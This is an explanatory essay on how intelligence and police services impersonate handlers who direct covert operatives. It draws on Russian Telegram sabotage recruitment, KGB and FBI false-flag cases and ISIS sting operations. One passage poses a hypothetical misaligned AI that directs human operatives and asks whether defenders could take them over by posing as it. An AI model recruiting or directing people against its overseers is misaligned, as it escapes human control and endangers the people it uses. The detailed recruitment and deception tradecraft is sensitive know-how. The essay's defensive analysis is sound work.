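# Impersonating the handler: how authorities take the place of whoever directs an operative, and whether it would work against an AI

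## Handlers, operatives and why the operative often cannot check who is in charge

An authority such as an intelligence service or a police force can impersonate a handler to direct people who believe their orders come from somebody else. These people are operatives, who carry out tasks for a hidden director for pay, out of belief, under pressure or unknowingly. A handler gives an operative instructions, pay and support, in person or remotely. The authority can pose as the handler, or as the organisation behind the handler, because operatives often have very little evidence about who is directing them.

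A Telegram chat from 10 July 2024 gives an idea of how little an operative may be told about who is in charge. A reporter posing as Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Russian-speaking land surveyor in Estonia, messaged an account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot") and asked whether he could earn some money. The recruiter behind the account soon suggested that he make a Molotov cocktail, practise with it in a forest and send a video. When the reporter asked about the money, the recruiter said it would come in cryptocurrency after a mission. The reporter belonged to a group of European newsrooms investigating how Russia finds saboteurs online. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), published by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, contains their account of the chat.

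### What a handler does

Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for the US Department of Defense, defines a handler as the officer or co-opted worker "directly responsible for the operational activities of an agent". In practice, a handler finds people, assesses them, sets them tasks, pays them and keeps up their confidence. The Privet Bot chat includes some of each of these activities.

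The account used advertisements to find recruits. Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers and ties to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, ran the account's appeal at least eight times in about a year, most recently with footage of "sabotage" in Romania that came from earlier, unrelated accidents. The recruiter began assessing Ivanov almost as soon as he said hello, asking for his name, date and place of birth, whereabouts and proof of identity, then about his military service and whether he had ever killed. The recruiter then offered him $10,000 or more to burn a Ukrainian military vehicle, burn a truck carrying military equipment, or kill "a fascist". Ivanov got some reassurance from a stock greeting about a shared cause and a few smiley faces, but the recruiter was otherwise brisk and at times rude.

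In *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), a Central Criminal Court judge found that Wagner, which Britain had banned as a terrorist organisation, had commissioned a fire at an east London warehouse on 20 March 2024. Businesses at the warehouse shipped goods to Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, arranged the attack after making contact with Privet Bot and a second account, Lucky Strike. In 2024, OCCRP had known of no sabotage linked to Privet Bot.

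An officer who meets an operative face to face can do much more than Privet Bot's recruiter did. In *Observations on the Double Agent*, written for other CIA officers in 1962, Begoum expected the officer to build rapport, sense the emotions behind a man's answers, and keep testing him with the polygraph, surveillance and record checks for as long as the case ran. Double-agent cases are among the most demanding operations, so this is handling at its most thorough. A remote handler gives up most of it. Privet Bot's recruiter told Earl to train by watching the Cold War television drama *The Americans* and using it as a manual, according to The Independent.

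In return, the handler stays safe and can recruit many people. The judge in Earl's case remarked that no Russian national had risked discovery or capture. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security institute, described the practice to OCCRP as "trash fishing" because few of the recruits prove useful but trying costs next to nothing. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, told CNN that for every recruit the authorities catch, Russia easily hires several more through Telegram.

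Online recruitment has since grown enormously. An investigation by the news outlet Vot Tak, published in English as LRT English's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026), counted more than 20 million Telegram job advertisements since the start of 2026 that concealed offers of arson and other sabotage. One recruiter told Vot Tak's reporter that he spent 18 hours a day at the computer and received 100 to 150 messages daily. He may have been exaggerating, but if the figures are roughly right, he cannot have known many of his operatives well.

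### What each side can see

A remote handler cannot watch an operative at work, so he makes the operative send proof. Vot Tak's recruiters wanted scouting footage to pass on to their bosses, and promised payment within an hour of an arson once they had verified it on video. A test task like Ivanov's forest exercise shows whether a recruit follows instructions, and a recruit who sends the film also gives the handler material that could incriminate him. After the London fire, Privet Bot's recruiter tightened the terms by requiring Earl to get his approval for the next fire and tell him the place and time in advance.

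The operative can check much less. The account that offered Vot Tak's reporter $1,500 to burn a NATO jeep in Lithuania went by the name Jan Pol, had an Afghan phone number, and had last posted in Persian in 2019. Its user then introduced himself as Sasha and said he was hiding from the authorities in Zhytomyr, Ukraine. An account that distributed advertisements under the name Ostap Solohubov still displayed a woman's Persian name and dozens of photographs of what appeared to be an Iranian family. Another user was buying up Telegram accounts at least ten years old, so a recruit cannot learn from an account's age who is using it now.

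It also doesn't help much if the recruiter names an employer. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* describes a Telegram recruitment video that ends with respects from Russian military intelligence. Anyone could have written that ending, or the pinned notice on the channel Sasha recommended to his recruits, which denies any connection with Russia.

The remaining check is payment, which comes late if it comes at all. The London fire did about £1.3 million of damage, but Earl's principals thought the work clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Jake Reeves, who found the arsonists for him, expected £8,000, but Earl told him that the job had not been up to Wagner standards and that he would get nothing. None of them had anyone to complain to. Even when payment arrives, it proves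 only that somebody with money wanted the job done, which would be just as true if an impersonator had paid.

Earl knew that he was dealing with supporters of Russia's war, but the people below him knew less. Someone online had told Reeves that the target was a "bad person". Reeves brought in a friend, Nii Mensah, and Mensah brought in two more men. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the three who carried out the attack did not know that they were working for Wagner. A German security official told OCCRP that low-level agents of this kind often cannot say whether their employer is a secret service or organised crime. Each person in such a chain takes the one above on trust, so somebody else could step in at any link.

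The imbalance has limits, because distance also makes it hard for the handler to check who the operative is. Privet Bot's recruiter kept talking to a man whose family, job and hobbies journalists had made up, even after receiving a forged identity document from him. But a handler who misjudges a recruit may lose only an account and some cryptocurrency, whereas Earl got 17 years in custody, all but two of them for what he did for Wagner.

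Police arrested Earl on 10 April 2024, and Privet Bot was still recruiting three months later. OCCRP judged that the account, despite its name, was mostly not automated, so a person was probably writing the messages. No newcomer could have told whether it was the same person who had written to Earl. Ivanov had no agreed phrase to ask for and no second way of reaching his handler.

### Three forms of impersonation

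An impersonator can step in before a person has any secret employer, while the person is looking for one, or after a real handler has taken charge. The impersonator has to do quite different things in each case.

False-flag recruitment means recruiting someone while pretending, from the first contact, to act for a different country or group. For example, a Norwegian counterintelligence officer might pose as a Chinese diplomat and write to a shipyard engineer, who agrees to sell drawings that he thinks will go to China but that stay in Oslo. Because the impersonator chooses the target and starts the conversation, he has no earlier correspondence to match and needs to control only his own channel. He does need to know the target, above all which country or group will appeal to him, and enough about the service he claims to represent to sound like it. Reagan's glossary covers two uses of the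 method. A service may pose as another country's to get information from someone who would refuse to help its real country, and counterintelligence officers may use a false flag to find out whether a suspected spy is willing to spy.

In an intercepted approach, an authority answers in place of the organisation that a would-be recruit is trying to reach. For instance, a student writes to what he thinks is the contact address of a banned militia, and a police officer replies as its recruiter. The recruit has already chosen the organisation and has his own motive for joining. The impersonator must control the place where the message arrives, or reply before the real organisation does, and must know roughly how a genuine recruiter would talk. The recruit has never dealt with the organisation, so he has little to compare the answer with. If Ivanov had been a real volunteer and a Western security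 service had been running Privet Bot, he could have read exactly the same messages.

In a takeover, an impersonator starts directing an operative who already has, or had, a real handler. For example, detectives might arrest the man who directs a courier, unlock his phone and send the courier a new delivery address. This is the hardest case for the impersonator, who must control the old channel or have a believable reason for opening a new one. He must also know what has passed between the handler and the operative, including debts, promises, turns of phrase and any agreed signs. And the real handler has to stay silent, because a single message from him could expose the impersonation.

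Begoum thought that something very close to a takeover hardly ever succeeds. He called the unwitting double agent, who believes he is serving one side while actually damaging it, "an extremely rare bird", because the deception takes manipulative skill of the highest order. This was a practitioner's judgement, not a count, and the agents he had in mind dealt with professional services, often over years. Someone like Earl, who has no face or voice to remember, may be easier to deceive, but the impersonator would still need access to the channel and knowledge of the history.

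### Double agents, infiltrators and people who do not know

These forms of impersonation are easy to confuse with older and better-known kinds of deception. A double agent is an operative who secretly changes sides. He knows whom he now works for, but his first handler does not. In Reagan's glossary, only one of the two opposing services is aware of the double contact. When someone impersonates a handler, the operative is the one deceived. An infiltrator joins a group as a fellow member and deceives his comrades about his loyalty, but he does not claim to be the person who gives them orders.

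An unwitting operative does not know that the work is secret or hostile. Officials and journalists often use the word more loosely, for anyone who does not know who the real employer is. In that sense the London arsonists were unwitting, though they knew they were setting fire to a building. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a person who sees nothing secret in a job has no reason to wonder who is behind it.

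The killing of Kim Jong-nam is a hard test of that definition. Kim, the half-brother of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, died in February 2017 after two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, both said they believed they were playing a prank for television. A North Korean called Ri Ji U recruited Siti Aisyah on 5 January 2017 for what she took to be a Japanese video show, according to AP's *Court told woman in Kim Jong Nam killing was paid for pranks*. A taxi driver had introduced them, her lawyer said in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea Paid Kim Murder Suspect for Pranks, Malaysian Investigator Testifies*. At a shopping mall, she watched someone else do a prank, then did three herself while Ri, who went by the name James, filmed.

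According to a friend's statement reported by the South China Morning Post, another North Korean, Ri Ji-hyon, recruited Doan. Doan's lawyer told the court that she had practised at an airport in Vietnam two weeks before the killing, an episode covered in BenarNews' *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*.

On the defence's account, the North Koreans did the ordinary work of handlers. They found two people, tried them out on small tasks, filmed the results and paid them. The television show was a kind of false flag, but the women, if they told the truth, thought they were working with a film crew and did not know that there was anything to hide. The engineer in the invented example knows that he is spying and is wrong only about who he is spying for.

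Prosecutors argued that the women's behaviour at the time showed they knew they had poison on their hands, as Fortune (2017) reported, and that North Korean agents had trained them. The paid pranks are consistent with either side's account, since the same rehearsals could deceive an innocent person or train a willing one. Four North Koreans whom prosecutors also considered involved had fled the country, so the court could not question them about what they had told the women. In August 2018, as Bernama's *Kim Jong-nam murder* (2018) records, the judge found a prima facie case and ordered both women to enter their defence. This meant the prosecution had produced enough evidence to require an answer, not that the judge had decided what the women knew. They are as clear an example of unwitting operatives as any if the defence was right, but not if the prosecution was, whoever they thought was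 paying them.

Now suppose the unseen handler is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Could defenders (the police, intelligence services and others trying to stop the AI and its operatives) take control of those operatives by claiming to be the AI?

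## Recruiting people under another country's or group's flag

In the 1980s, KGB officers in North Africa had trouble getting Americans to talk to them. US missions there told their staff to avoid contact with Soviet officials beyond what the job required, and many obeyed even if they had nothing against the Soviet Union. In a secret 54-page overview written in 1988 for officers dealing with Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia, a KGB author looked for ways round this, including recruiting people in somebody else's name. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) contains extracts from the overview and summarizes the rest.

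### Why a service hides its name

A false flag lets a service appeal to motives that it could not use under its own name. The KGB author thought it "extremely rare" to find a US official with useful access who felt close to the Soviet Union and would keep up relations with a Soviet citizen. But an official who did not feel that way might do favours for a European company, and a Moroccan clerk at the embassy might feel he had no choice but to help his own country's security service.

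Recruiting under a false flag also shifts blame away from the service behind the operation. In one of the author's examples, the KGB openly recruited "M", a counterintelligence officer in the host country. M then recruited a technical employee at the American consulate, telling him that he would be working for the local service. With the employee's help, the Soviets carried out a technical operation, probably the planting of listening devices. The Americans eventually found the hiding places but could not connect them with the KGB, and the employee never gave M away because he feared reprisals from the local service. This flag was unusually strong because M really did belong to the service he claimed to represent, so the employee could have checked M's identity thoroughly without discovering the deception.

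The country that recruiters pretend to work for is sometimes blamed for what they do. Perry (2012), in *Foreign Policy*, reported that officers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni militant group based in Pakistan that attacked officials and civilians in Iran. The Israelis carried US passports and plenty of dollars, and met Jundallah officials in London and elsewhere. Reports in 2007 and 2008 accused the CIA of secretly supporting Jundallah, but according to Perry's sources, the United States had barred even incidental contact with the group.

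Perry relied on US intelligence memos that he described but did not publish. The people who wrote them had investigated the accusations against the CIA and rejected them. His two main sources were serving US intelligence officers, one of whom had read the memos while the other knew the case well. Four retired officers confirmed that the operation had existed. Perry named none of the six. The CIA and the White House had not commented when the article went to press, and the Mossad did not respond. A senior Israeli official, also unnamed, then dismissed the story as "absolute nonsense", according to The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report*.

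Six sources is a good number for a story like this, but all of them had worked for a government that wanted to show it had never backed Jundallah, and they may have depended on the same few CIA field reports. A blog post, emptywheel's *Foreign Policy’s “False Flag”*, objects that Perry did not explain whom the Israelis were trying to deceive or why. The recruits are the obvious answer, since men who would refuse Israel might accept American money. The Mossad may also have wanted Iran to blame Washington, and one of Perry's sources said the White House worried that the programme put Americans at risk. Perry's account does not cover what the recruits believed, and even if the meetings happened as his sources described, some of the men may have guessed who was paying.

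### Choosing a flag and backing it up

The KGB's method depended on what it called a recruiter agent, a trained outsider who recruited others under the KGB's direction. The 1988 author wanted the flag to match the agent's job or social position, so that he could use it confidently. A former senior diplomat with nationalist views could recruit for a nationalist organisation, and a technician in a French or Spanish office could recruit for that office. A member of a party that sympathised with the Egyptian or Iraqi government could claim to represent that government's intelligence service.

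The flag also had to suit the target. The author insisted that anyone recruiting an Arab belong to the same ethnic group or branch of Islam as the target. Palestinian employees of American missions might respond to one of the many Palestinian organisations, each of which had its own intelligence service. The author considered secretaries and typists lonely and interested in money, and the best results with them came from recruiters who claimed to represent oil companies, banks or trading firms.

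A recruiter then needs evidence for his story, and he can only ask for things that his supposed employer would want. Here too the author preferred to use as much truth as possible. One suggestion was to recruit a Frenchman with a fairly high position at Alstom, an engineering company that competed with American firms in most of Africa. He could naturally cultivate an economic official at the US embassy, since a competitor would be curious about American business plans. But if he asked about the embassy's ciphers, the official would have good reason to be suspicious.

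The overview describes several failures. A newspaper correspondent became friendly with a local employee of an American mission but kept postponing the recruitment talk, and eventually admitted that he did not dare to reveal himself. A businessman recruited an American secretary under the flag of a European firm and falsely told the KGB that they were lovers. She lost interest in him when she had the chance of a profitable marriage. The KGB used another man as a recruiter for years, and discovered two years after he left the country that he had worked for local intelligence from the beginning. The overview advises officers to keep checking the flag as well as the agent.

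False flags also took a long time to prepare, because finding and training a recruiter agent took two to three years. In 1980–1983, recruiter agents brought in only 15% of the network's agents, while KGB officers recruited more than 80% themselves. The author complained that officers used false flags "very rarely" and blamed mainly a shortage of qualified recruiters. These admissions are more believable than the successes, because the author wrote the overview to argue for using such recruiters more and so had a motive to choose encouraging examples.

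### The FBI's South African flag

The FBI hardly had to choose a flag for Theresa Squillacote, because she had already chosen one. Traxler, a US federal appeals court judge, gave the following account of her case in *United States of America v. Theresa Marie Squillacote* (2000). He viewed the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the government, as appeal judges do after a conviction.

Squillacote's husband, Kurt Stand, worked for East German foreign intelligence and brought her in around 1980. Their handler was Lothar Ziemer, an officer with whom she had a long affair. She went to law school on the service's advice, and in 1991 she got a permanent job at the US Department of Defense. By then East Germany no longer existed. Ziemer went on to work with the KGB, and German authorities arrested him in 1992.

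Squillacote began looking for what she called "another connection". In 1994 she went to Amsterdam to see an old acquaintance who had been convicted of spying for North Vietnam, but he took no action. In June 1995, using the name Lisa Martin and a post office box, she wrote to Ronnie Kasrils, a Communist who was South Africa's deputy defence minister. She spent months on the letter, which was mostly about the collapse of socialism, but she hoped he would read between the lines. Kasrils thanked her in a Christmas card, which reached her in February 1996 and thrilled her.

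The FBI had been monitoring her home and telephone since January and knew all this. It also knew that Ziemer had broken off the relationship that spring and that she was being treated for depression. In June its behavioural analysts drew up a plan, which the couple's lawyers later reproduced for the Supreme Court in their *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Robbins, Sauber and colleagues, 2000).

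The analysts expected Squillacote to grieve for Ziemer for about a year and wanted to take advantage of her vulnerability then. They proposed putting a letter from Kasrils in her post office box to announce a personal emissary from South African intelligence. They wanted the emissary to be a mature man, a father figure with Ziemer's dedication and professional manner, who would praise her a little but remain somewhat aloof. They said he should come from out of town so that she could not call him whenever she liked. They suggested he might be the son of a couple who had left South Africa around 1950, when many Communists did, which would presumably explain an American accent.

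She was to travel to New York by a roundabout route because this would add "excitement and intrigue". At the hotel, the emissary would give her a biography, which was her favourite kind of book, and would end the meeting early enough to leave her wanting more attention.

The analysts thought that he could establish his identity with only a general knowledge of her correspondence with Kasrils, and that he didn't have to know Kasrils personally. They also suggested that she bring the forged letter to the meeting, so she would be busy proving her own identity when she had the most reason to ask for proof of his.

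At the first meeting, the emissary would appeal to their shared hopes for the new South Africa, find out how far she was willing to help, and discuss money only if she raised it. Once she had come to depend on him, he could ask about her earlier contacts and whether anyone else could help. A foreign service might well ask a new source the same questions, and the FBI wanted the answers for its investigation.

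The forged letter arrived in September 1996, and from October Squillacote met the undercover agent four times, once with Stand and their two children. At the agent's request, she wrote an account of her work with Ziemer. In December she told Ziemer about the new connection and asked if he was interested. By her account he said yes five times, so an experienced intelligence officer apparently saw no trap either, though he heard of it secondhand. At the second meeting, in January 1997, she gave the agent four secret documents, including a CIA report and Pentagon planning papers. He had never asked for documents, and she had obtained one of the four before she met him. The FBI arrested the couple in October 1997. A jury convicted them, and Traxler's court upheld the convictions.

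This is the best documented of the cases, but it is hard to say how much the psychological tailoring contributed. Squillacote had been searching for a new intelligence service for years and already admired Kasrils, so a plain letter in his name might have worked just as well. The analysts called their assessment "as much an art form as a science". The case is also a borderline false flag. Traxler called it one, but Squillacote had written to Kasrils first and the FBI answered in his place, which is close to intercepting an approach. The FBI also copied Ziemer's manner but never claimed to be him.

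### Russian recruiters in the name of Ukraine's security service

The FBI monitored Squillacote and Stand for 550 consecutive days and sent an agent to meet her in person, but a recruiter on a messaging app can work without long surveillance or a meeting. In June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU, or SBU in Ukrainian) warned that Russian officers were posing as its investigators to recruit Ukrainians for sabotage. According to Zadorozhnyy's *Russia impersonating Ukraine's security service to recruit saboteurs, SBU warns*, the agency considered the tactic new for Russia in this war. The recruiters had earlier concentrated on teenagers but were increasingly approaching elderly people. By July 2026 the SSU (2026) was reporting that it and the police had uncovered dozens of attempts since the start of the year.

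These are statements by one side in a war about the other, and they describe a fairly consistent scheme. The recruiters take personal details from the customer databases of online shops. They call or message someone, posing as an officer of the SSU or the police, and send a summons for questioning with the forged signature of a senior SSU official. A typical charge is buying medicines from Russian websites. The supposed officer offers to have the case dropped if the person does some work for him, or sometimes demands money instead.

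The work may start with watching somebody or carrying a parcel and progress to buying chemicals, building a bomb or burning a military vehicle. As Zadorozhnyy noted, some recruiters also make people install phone software that reports their location and activity, so a handler can supervise them remotely.

Other callers have claimed to be from military intelligence or an anti-corruption agency, according to Ukrinform's *Russian intel steps up recruitment of Ukrainians for terror attacks, SSU warns*. In September 2026 the SSU also reported a growing number of fake Ukrainian government pages. Zoria (2026), in *Russia is stepping up fake Ukrainian government pages as bait*, wrote that Russian intelligence uses them to spread disinformation and collect data on subscribers. Subscribers would make good targets because they have already mistaken the page for their own government's.

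Elsewhere in Europe, Russian recruiters mostly rely on money or on a hold over people they have already compromised. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainians think their own security service is calling—it's Russia recruiting saboteurs* (2026) contrasts this with recruitment in Ukraine, where the targets believe they are dealing with their own state. Dylan Earl, who arranged the London warehouse fire for Wagner, knew that he was helping Russia. Many Ukrainians would refuse to knowingly help Russia for any fee but might obey someone they took for an officer from Kyiv.

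The SSU has described how this worked on a man from Kamianske, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, who had served in the earlier fighting in eastern Ukraine. In an undated statement, it accused the FSB, Russia's security service, of using him in a plot to kill Serhii Filimonov, commander of Ukraine's Wolves of Da Vinci battalion.

A woman posing as an SSU employee contacted the man on social media. She told him that an online shop where he had ordered medicines was funding Russian troops and that he faced a criminal case for treason. The order seems to have been real, which would have made the accusation much easier to believe. A forged summons followed, then an offer to close the case if he cooperated, and then an application form to join the SSU, all within a few messages.

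His handler sent him to Kyiv to rent a flat and watch Filimonov's car. She told him Filimonov was a traitor who guided Russian strikes on the city, and after one heavy missile attack he heard that Filimonov was responsible. He sent back photographs of the courtyard and notes on Filimonov's movements, and wrote that he was ready to die fighting the occupiers. Finally, the handler told him where to find a cache of automatic weapons and instructed him to kill Filimonov. SSU officers detained him as he left the building with a loaded weapon.

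Each request made sense within the story. A service that hunts traitors needs somebody to watch them, and the missile attack gave the man a reason for anger that the handler didn't have to invent. The last request is harder to explain, because a lawful agency would hardly order someone it had recently accused of treason to kill. If the SSU's account is right, he was by then so committed to the story that this did not stop him.

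On 31 July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ihor Obolensky, the commander of the Khartiia Corps of Ukraine's National Guard, had survived an assassination attempt. The SSU said that Russian intelligence had recruited the suspect, a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv, while posing as the SSU and told him that Obolensky worked for the enemy. As proof, his handler sent him an AI-generated image of Obolensky in Red Square wearing a T-shirt with the letter Z, a symbol of support for the Russian invasion. The handler also arranged for a courier to bring the suspect a gun.

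The man came up behind Obolensky, but the weapon failed, according to law enforcement sources cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Khartiia brigade commander Obolienskyi targeted in assassination attempt, Zelensky says* (2026). Gwara Media's *Man tried to assassinate Khartiia Corps commander, Zelenskyy says* reports that the story of the false SSU officers came from what the suspect told police.

A man caught with a gun has good reason to say he thought he was serving his country. The SSU also has a reason to agree, because a deceived patriot is less embarrassing in wartime than a willing traitor. In Filimonov's case, the SSU seized the phone the man had used to contact his handler, so a court could check his account against the messages. Having been deceived would not necessarily clear either man. The SSU named the first a suspect in illegal weapons possession and was preparing to name the second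 a suspect in murder and weapons offences.

Russia makes much the same accusation against Ukraine. In August 2025 the FSB announced that Ukrainian secret services, posing as Russian security forces on WhatsApp and Telegram, had recruited five female pensioners to kill Russian servicemen. The FSB said fraudsters had already taken the money the women made from selling their flats. Hoping to get it back, the women watched servicemen and stored explosives disguised as household items, which they were to hand to the soldiers in person. The FSB added that the explosions would have killed the women too. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia claims Ukraine recruited pensioners via WhatsApp and Telegram* attributes this account to the FSB, as relayed by a state news agency.

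The FSB is as much a party to the war as the SSU, and it gave less detail than the SSU did about Filimonov. Its announcement was also convenient, because Russian mobile operators were considering a block on calls through foreign messaging apps, under pressure from the security services. Still, the method is plausible for either side. In both countries' accounts, recruiters approach someone in trouble, often trouble the recruiters caused, and offer a way out in the name of the state. Russian security officers also pose as Ukrainians to catch dissidents in Russia.

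### How often it works

None of these cases includes a count of the people who refused. The SSU's "dozens" are attempts that the authorities uncovered, and nobody has published the total number of calls and messages. Suppose that 20 people carried out a task. The news reports would read the same whether Russian recruiters had approached 200 people and succeeded with one in ten, or approached 20,000 and succeeded with one in a thousand.

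Published cases are a poor guide to how often this kind of recruitment succeeds. Targets who hang up rarely make the news, and neither do the best successes, in which the target goes on believing in the French company or the local police and no one ever finds out. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate the success rate. The rate also matters less to an intelligence service than it used to. The KGB spent two or three years preparing a recruiter and could not tolerate many failures, whereas someone sending forged summonses from a desk in Russia can fail many times and keep going.

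The cases show that some people will hand over secrets to an organisation without verifying its identity and, if the SSU is right, take up a gun for it. It helps if the flag fits something they already want or fear. But none of these impersonators had to replace a handler the target already knew. Squillacote had never met a South African intelligence officer, and the man from Kamianske had no genuine investigator to compare with the woman online. He could, however, have telephoned the real SSU, as it publicly asks people to do.

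## Answering in place of the handler a recruit is looking for

The man from Kamianske could have called the real SSU, but Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist group that once ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria, has no public phone number. Someone who wants to join has to show interest where its members might notice, usually online, and hope for a reply. Police and intelligence services watch the same places and can reply in the group's name.

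An intercepted approach usually begins when the recruit comments on propaganda, sends a letter or fills in a form on a website. An officer or a paid source replies as a member of the group and moves the conversation to a private channel. Once the impersonator knows what the recruit believes, he gives him a task, such as sending a little money or photographing a building. Unlike a real handler, who wants the work done, the impersonator mainly wants evidence, so he can set tasks that would be useless to the group. The arrest often happens at a meeting that the recruit believes is the next step in his service.

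Impersonation is easiest when the recruit is still looking for a handler, because he has chosen the organisation but never dealt with it. An impersonator who reaches him before a real handler does can start his own conversation, unlike the British role-players who replaced lost Islamic State contacts and had to continue someone else's.

### John Michael Garza and the fighter in Iraq

In October 2025 an undercover employee of the New York Police Department (NYPD) noticed an Instagram account that followed several pro-ISIS accounts and had commented on a pro-ISIS post. The comment consisted of emojis, a Homeland Security officer later testified. The account belonged to John Michael Garza, a 21-year-old in Midlothian, Texas, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Man Charged with Providing Bomb Components and Funding*. The description below follows the prosecution's version of events at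 the time of Garza's arrest, which his lawyer disputes in part.

According to the criminal complaint, as reported in the New York Daily News's *Feds* (2025), the undercover wrote to Garza on 13 October and said they "had mutual brothers in common". He suggested moving to WhatsApp, and Garza opened an account the next day. The undercover described himself as an ISIS fighter in Baghdad and Mosul who was training with other men and short of equipment, which gave him a reason to ask for money later. On 13 November Garza sent him a video of a suicide bomber and called it his dream.

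About a week later the undercover told Garza that he had set up a cryptocurrency wallet, and Garza sent him $20. *Texas man accused of trying to support ISIS ordered held pending trial* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Garza made several payments of about that size. The sums were probably too small to arm anyone, but they helped prosecutors charge him with attempting to support a terrorist organisation.

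When the undercover mentioned buying explosives, Garza offered to make a bomb himself from videos he had watched. On 5 December the undercover asked him to get components for a "brother" in the United States and teach the man how to use them. Garza agreed but worried that the brother might be "fake and a cop". His suspicion was correct, and the person he confided in was also working for the police. The undercover told him several times not to do anything he didn't want to do, and Garza began buying the ingredients.

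Garza expected to meet the brother, a second undercover officer, in a Dallas park on 22 December. Because of scheduling problems, he agreed instead to meet another brother, an FBI agent, near a Walmart that evening, though Deliso's report puts this meeting in a Dallas park. The two men exchanged the recognition phrase "green bird", which had been agreed beforehand so that they could identify each other. The phrase could show Garza only that the stranger had some connection with the man on WhatsApp, who was also an undercover officer.

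He handed over three chemicals and explained how to mix them. Agents arrested him at home 40 minutes later and found what they took to be a detonator. According to the Daily News, he told them the chemicals were for treating wounds and cleaning drains. On 30 December a judge ordered him to stay in custody until trial.

Garza is an imperfect example of an intercepted approach, because he had not written to ISIS and the undercover sent the first message. But he had shown his sympathies in public, where a recruiter might look. The line about mutual brothers made a stranger's message seem like a response to his activity.

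### Mohamed Sagha and the paid source

The person playing the handler does not have to be an officer. In October 2025, Mohamed Sagha, a 22-year-old in Wayne, New Jersey, met a man online whom the FBI paid to pose as an ISIS member. Welter (2026), an FBI agent, set out the allegations in *United States of America v. Mohamad Sagha* when he applied for the criminal charge.

In January 2026 the source wrote that he had reached his destination, meaning ISIS territory in Syria. He sent a photograph of himself in a truck with an ISIS flag and told Sagha to delete it. A real fighter might well have said the same, but the instruction also made it less likely that anyone would examine the picture later. In March he sent another of himself sitting on a rug with his face covered, holding what looked like an assault rifle. Neither picture could show where he was or whom he worked for.

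Sagha seems to have believed him. In February he mentioned that he had told another supporter about a contact in Syria, and that he planned to meet this supporter in Canada. Welter took the contact to be the source. If so, Sagha was now vouching for the impersonator to other people. On 2 March the source asked Sagha to renew his pledge of allegiance to ISIS, though there is no evidence that Sagha did. In the same conversation the source said that he was not the emir, or leader, of his group. This may have been a useful precaution, since an ordinary fighter would be expected to know less than a leader.

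Sagha set out for Canada a week later but failed to get there and went home. He had also talked to the source about attacking a Jewish place of worship or a National Guard site. But the charge concerns a subscription to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides an internet user's location. On 31 May the source brought up an ISIS publication that recommended VPNs, and Sagha offered to buy one for the source and the "brothers". He bought a plan for up to five users and explained how to use it.

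A paid source has a financial reason to keep an investigation going. Welter wrote that this source had given reliable information before, had no known criminal history and recorded his conversations on FBI-approved devices. The recordings matter most, because a court can use them to check who suggested what. The Justice Department's *Passaic Man Charged with Attempting to Provide Material Support to ISIS* (2026) adds that Sagha was ordered detained after his first court appearance on 8 June.

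### Mohamed Mohamud and the messages that got no answer

Mohamed Osman Mohamud, a student in Oregon, had more to compare an impersonator with. In 2009 he exchanged about 150 emails with Samir Khan, who published an online magazine for supporters of al-Qaeda, and wrote four articles for the magazine. He also kept in touch with Amro Al-Ali, a Saudi he had met at a Portland mosque. Saudi officials suspected Al-Ali of links to terrorist groups.

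According to an FBI affidavit summarised in the Justice Department's *Oregon Resident Arrested in Plot to Bomb Christmas Tree Lighting Ceremony* (2010), in December 2009 Mohamud talked with an associate overseas about going to Pakistan for jihad. The associate, apparently Al-Ali, gave him the name and email address of a second man, whom Mohamud tried several times to reach without success. In June 2010 an FBI agent wrote to Mohamud, posing as an associate of the first man.

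The failed messages would help explain why Mohamud responded so readily, but they come from the affidavit. Owens (2016), the appeal judge in *United States v. Mohamud*, leaves them out of his statement of the facts, though he describes the FBI's emails closely. The agent, who called himself Youssef, apologised for a delay because "we've been on the move" and asked whether Mohamud was "still able to help the brothers". The word "still" implied an earlier understanding that Youssef did not have to describe. Mohamud supplied the details himself, replying that he was supposed to travel the year before but his family had betrayed him.

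Before their first meeting, Mohamud warned Youssef that he would ask questions to make sure Youssef was not a spy. He wrote that only Al-Ali could have passed on his email address, so he wanted to know how Youssef knew Al-Ali. Youssef praised his caution. The FBI knew that Youssef could not answer many questions about Al-Ali, so it invented a religious "council" as an intermediary between the two. When Mohamud asked about the address, Youssef said the council had forwarded it.

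Mohamud had asked a good question and then accepted an answer he could not check. Writing to Al-Ali would have been a better test, although the reply might have taken months or never come. Like Sagha's source, Youssef had presented himself as a minor figure who could not be expected to know everything.

At that first meeting, on 30 July, Youssef offered Mohamud five ways of being a good Muslim, from praying five times a day to becoming a martyr. Mohamud chose to become "operational", which he said meant parking a car full of explosives near a target and detonating it. Youssef's recorder had a flat battery and an agent listening by radio missed the first ten minutes, so the evidence for this conversation is weaker than for the later ones, which the FBI recorded.

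In August Mohamud named his target, the Christmas tree lighting in central Portland. Youssef and a second agent told him more than once that he could withdraw, but they also gave him $2,800 and told him to buy bomb components, choose a parking place and rent a flat without a roommate, which made it easier for the FBI to watch him. On 26 November he dialled a number that he thought would set off a van bomb, and was dialling again when agents arrested him. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 30 years.

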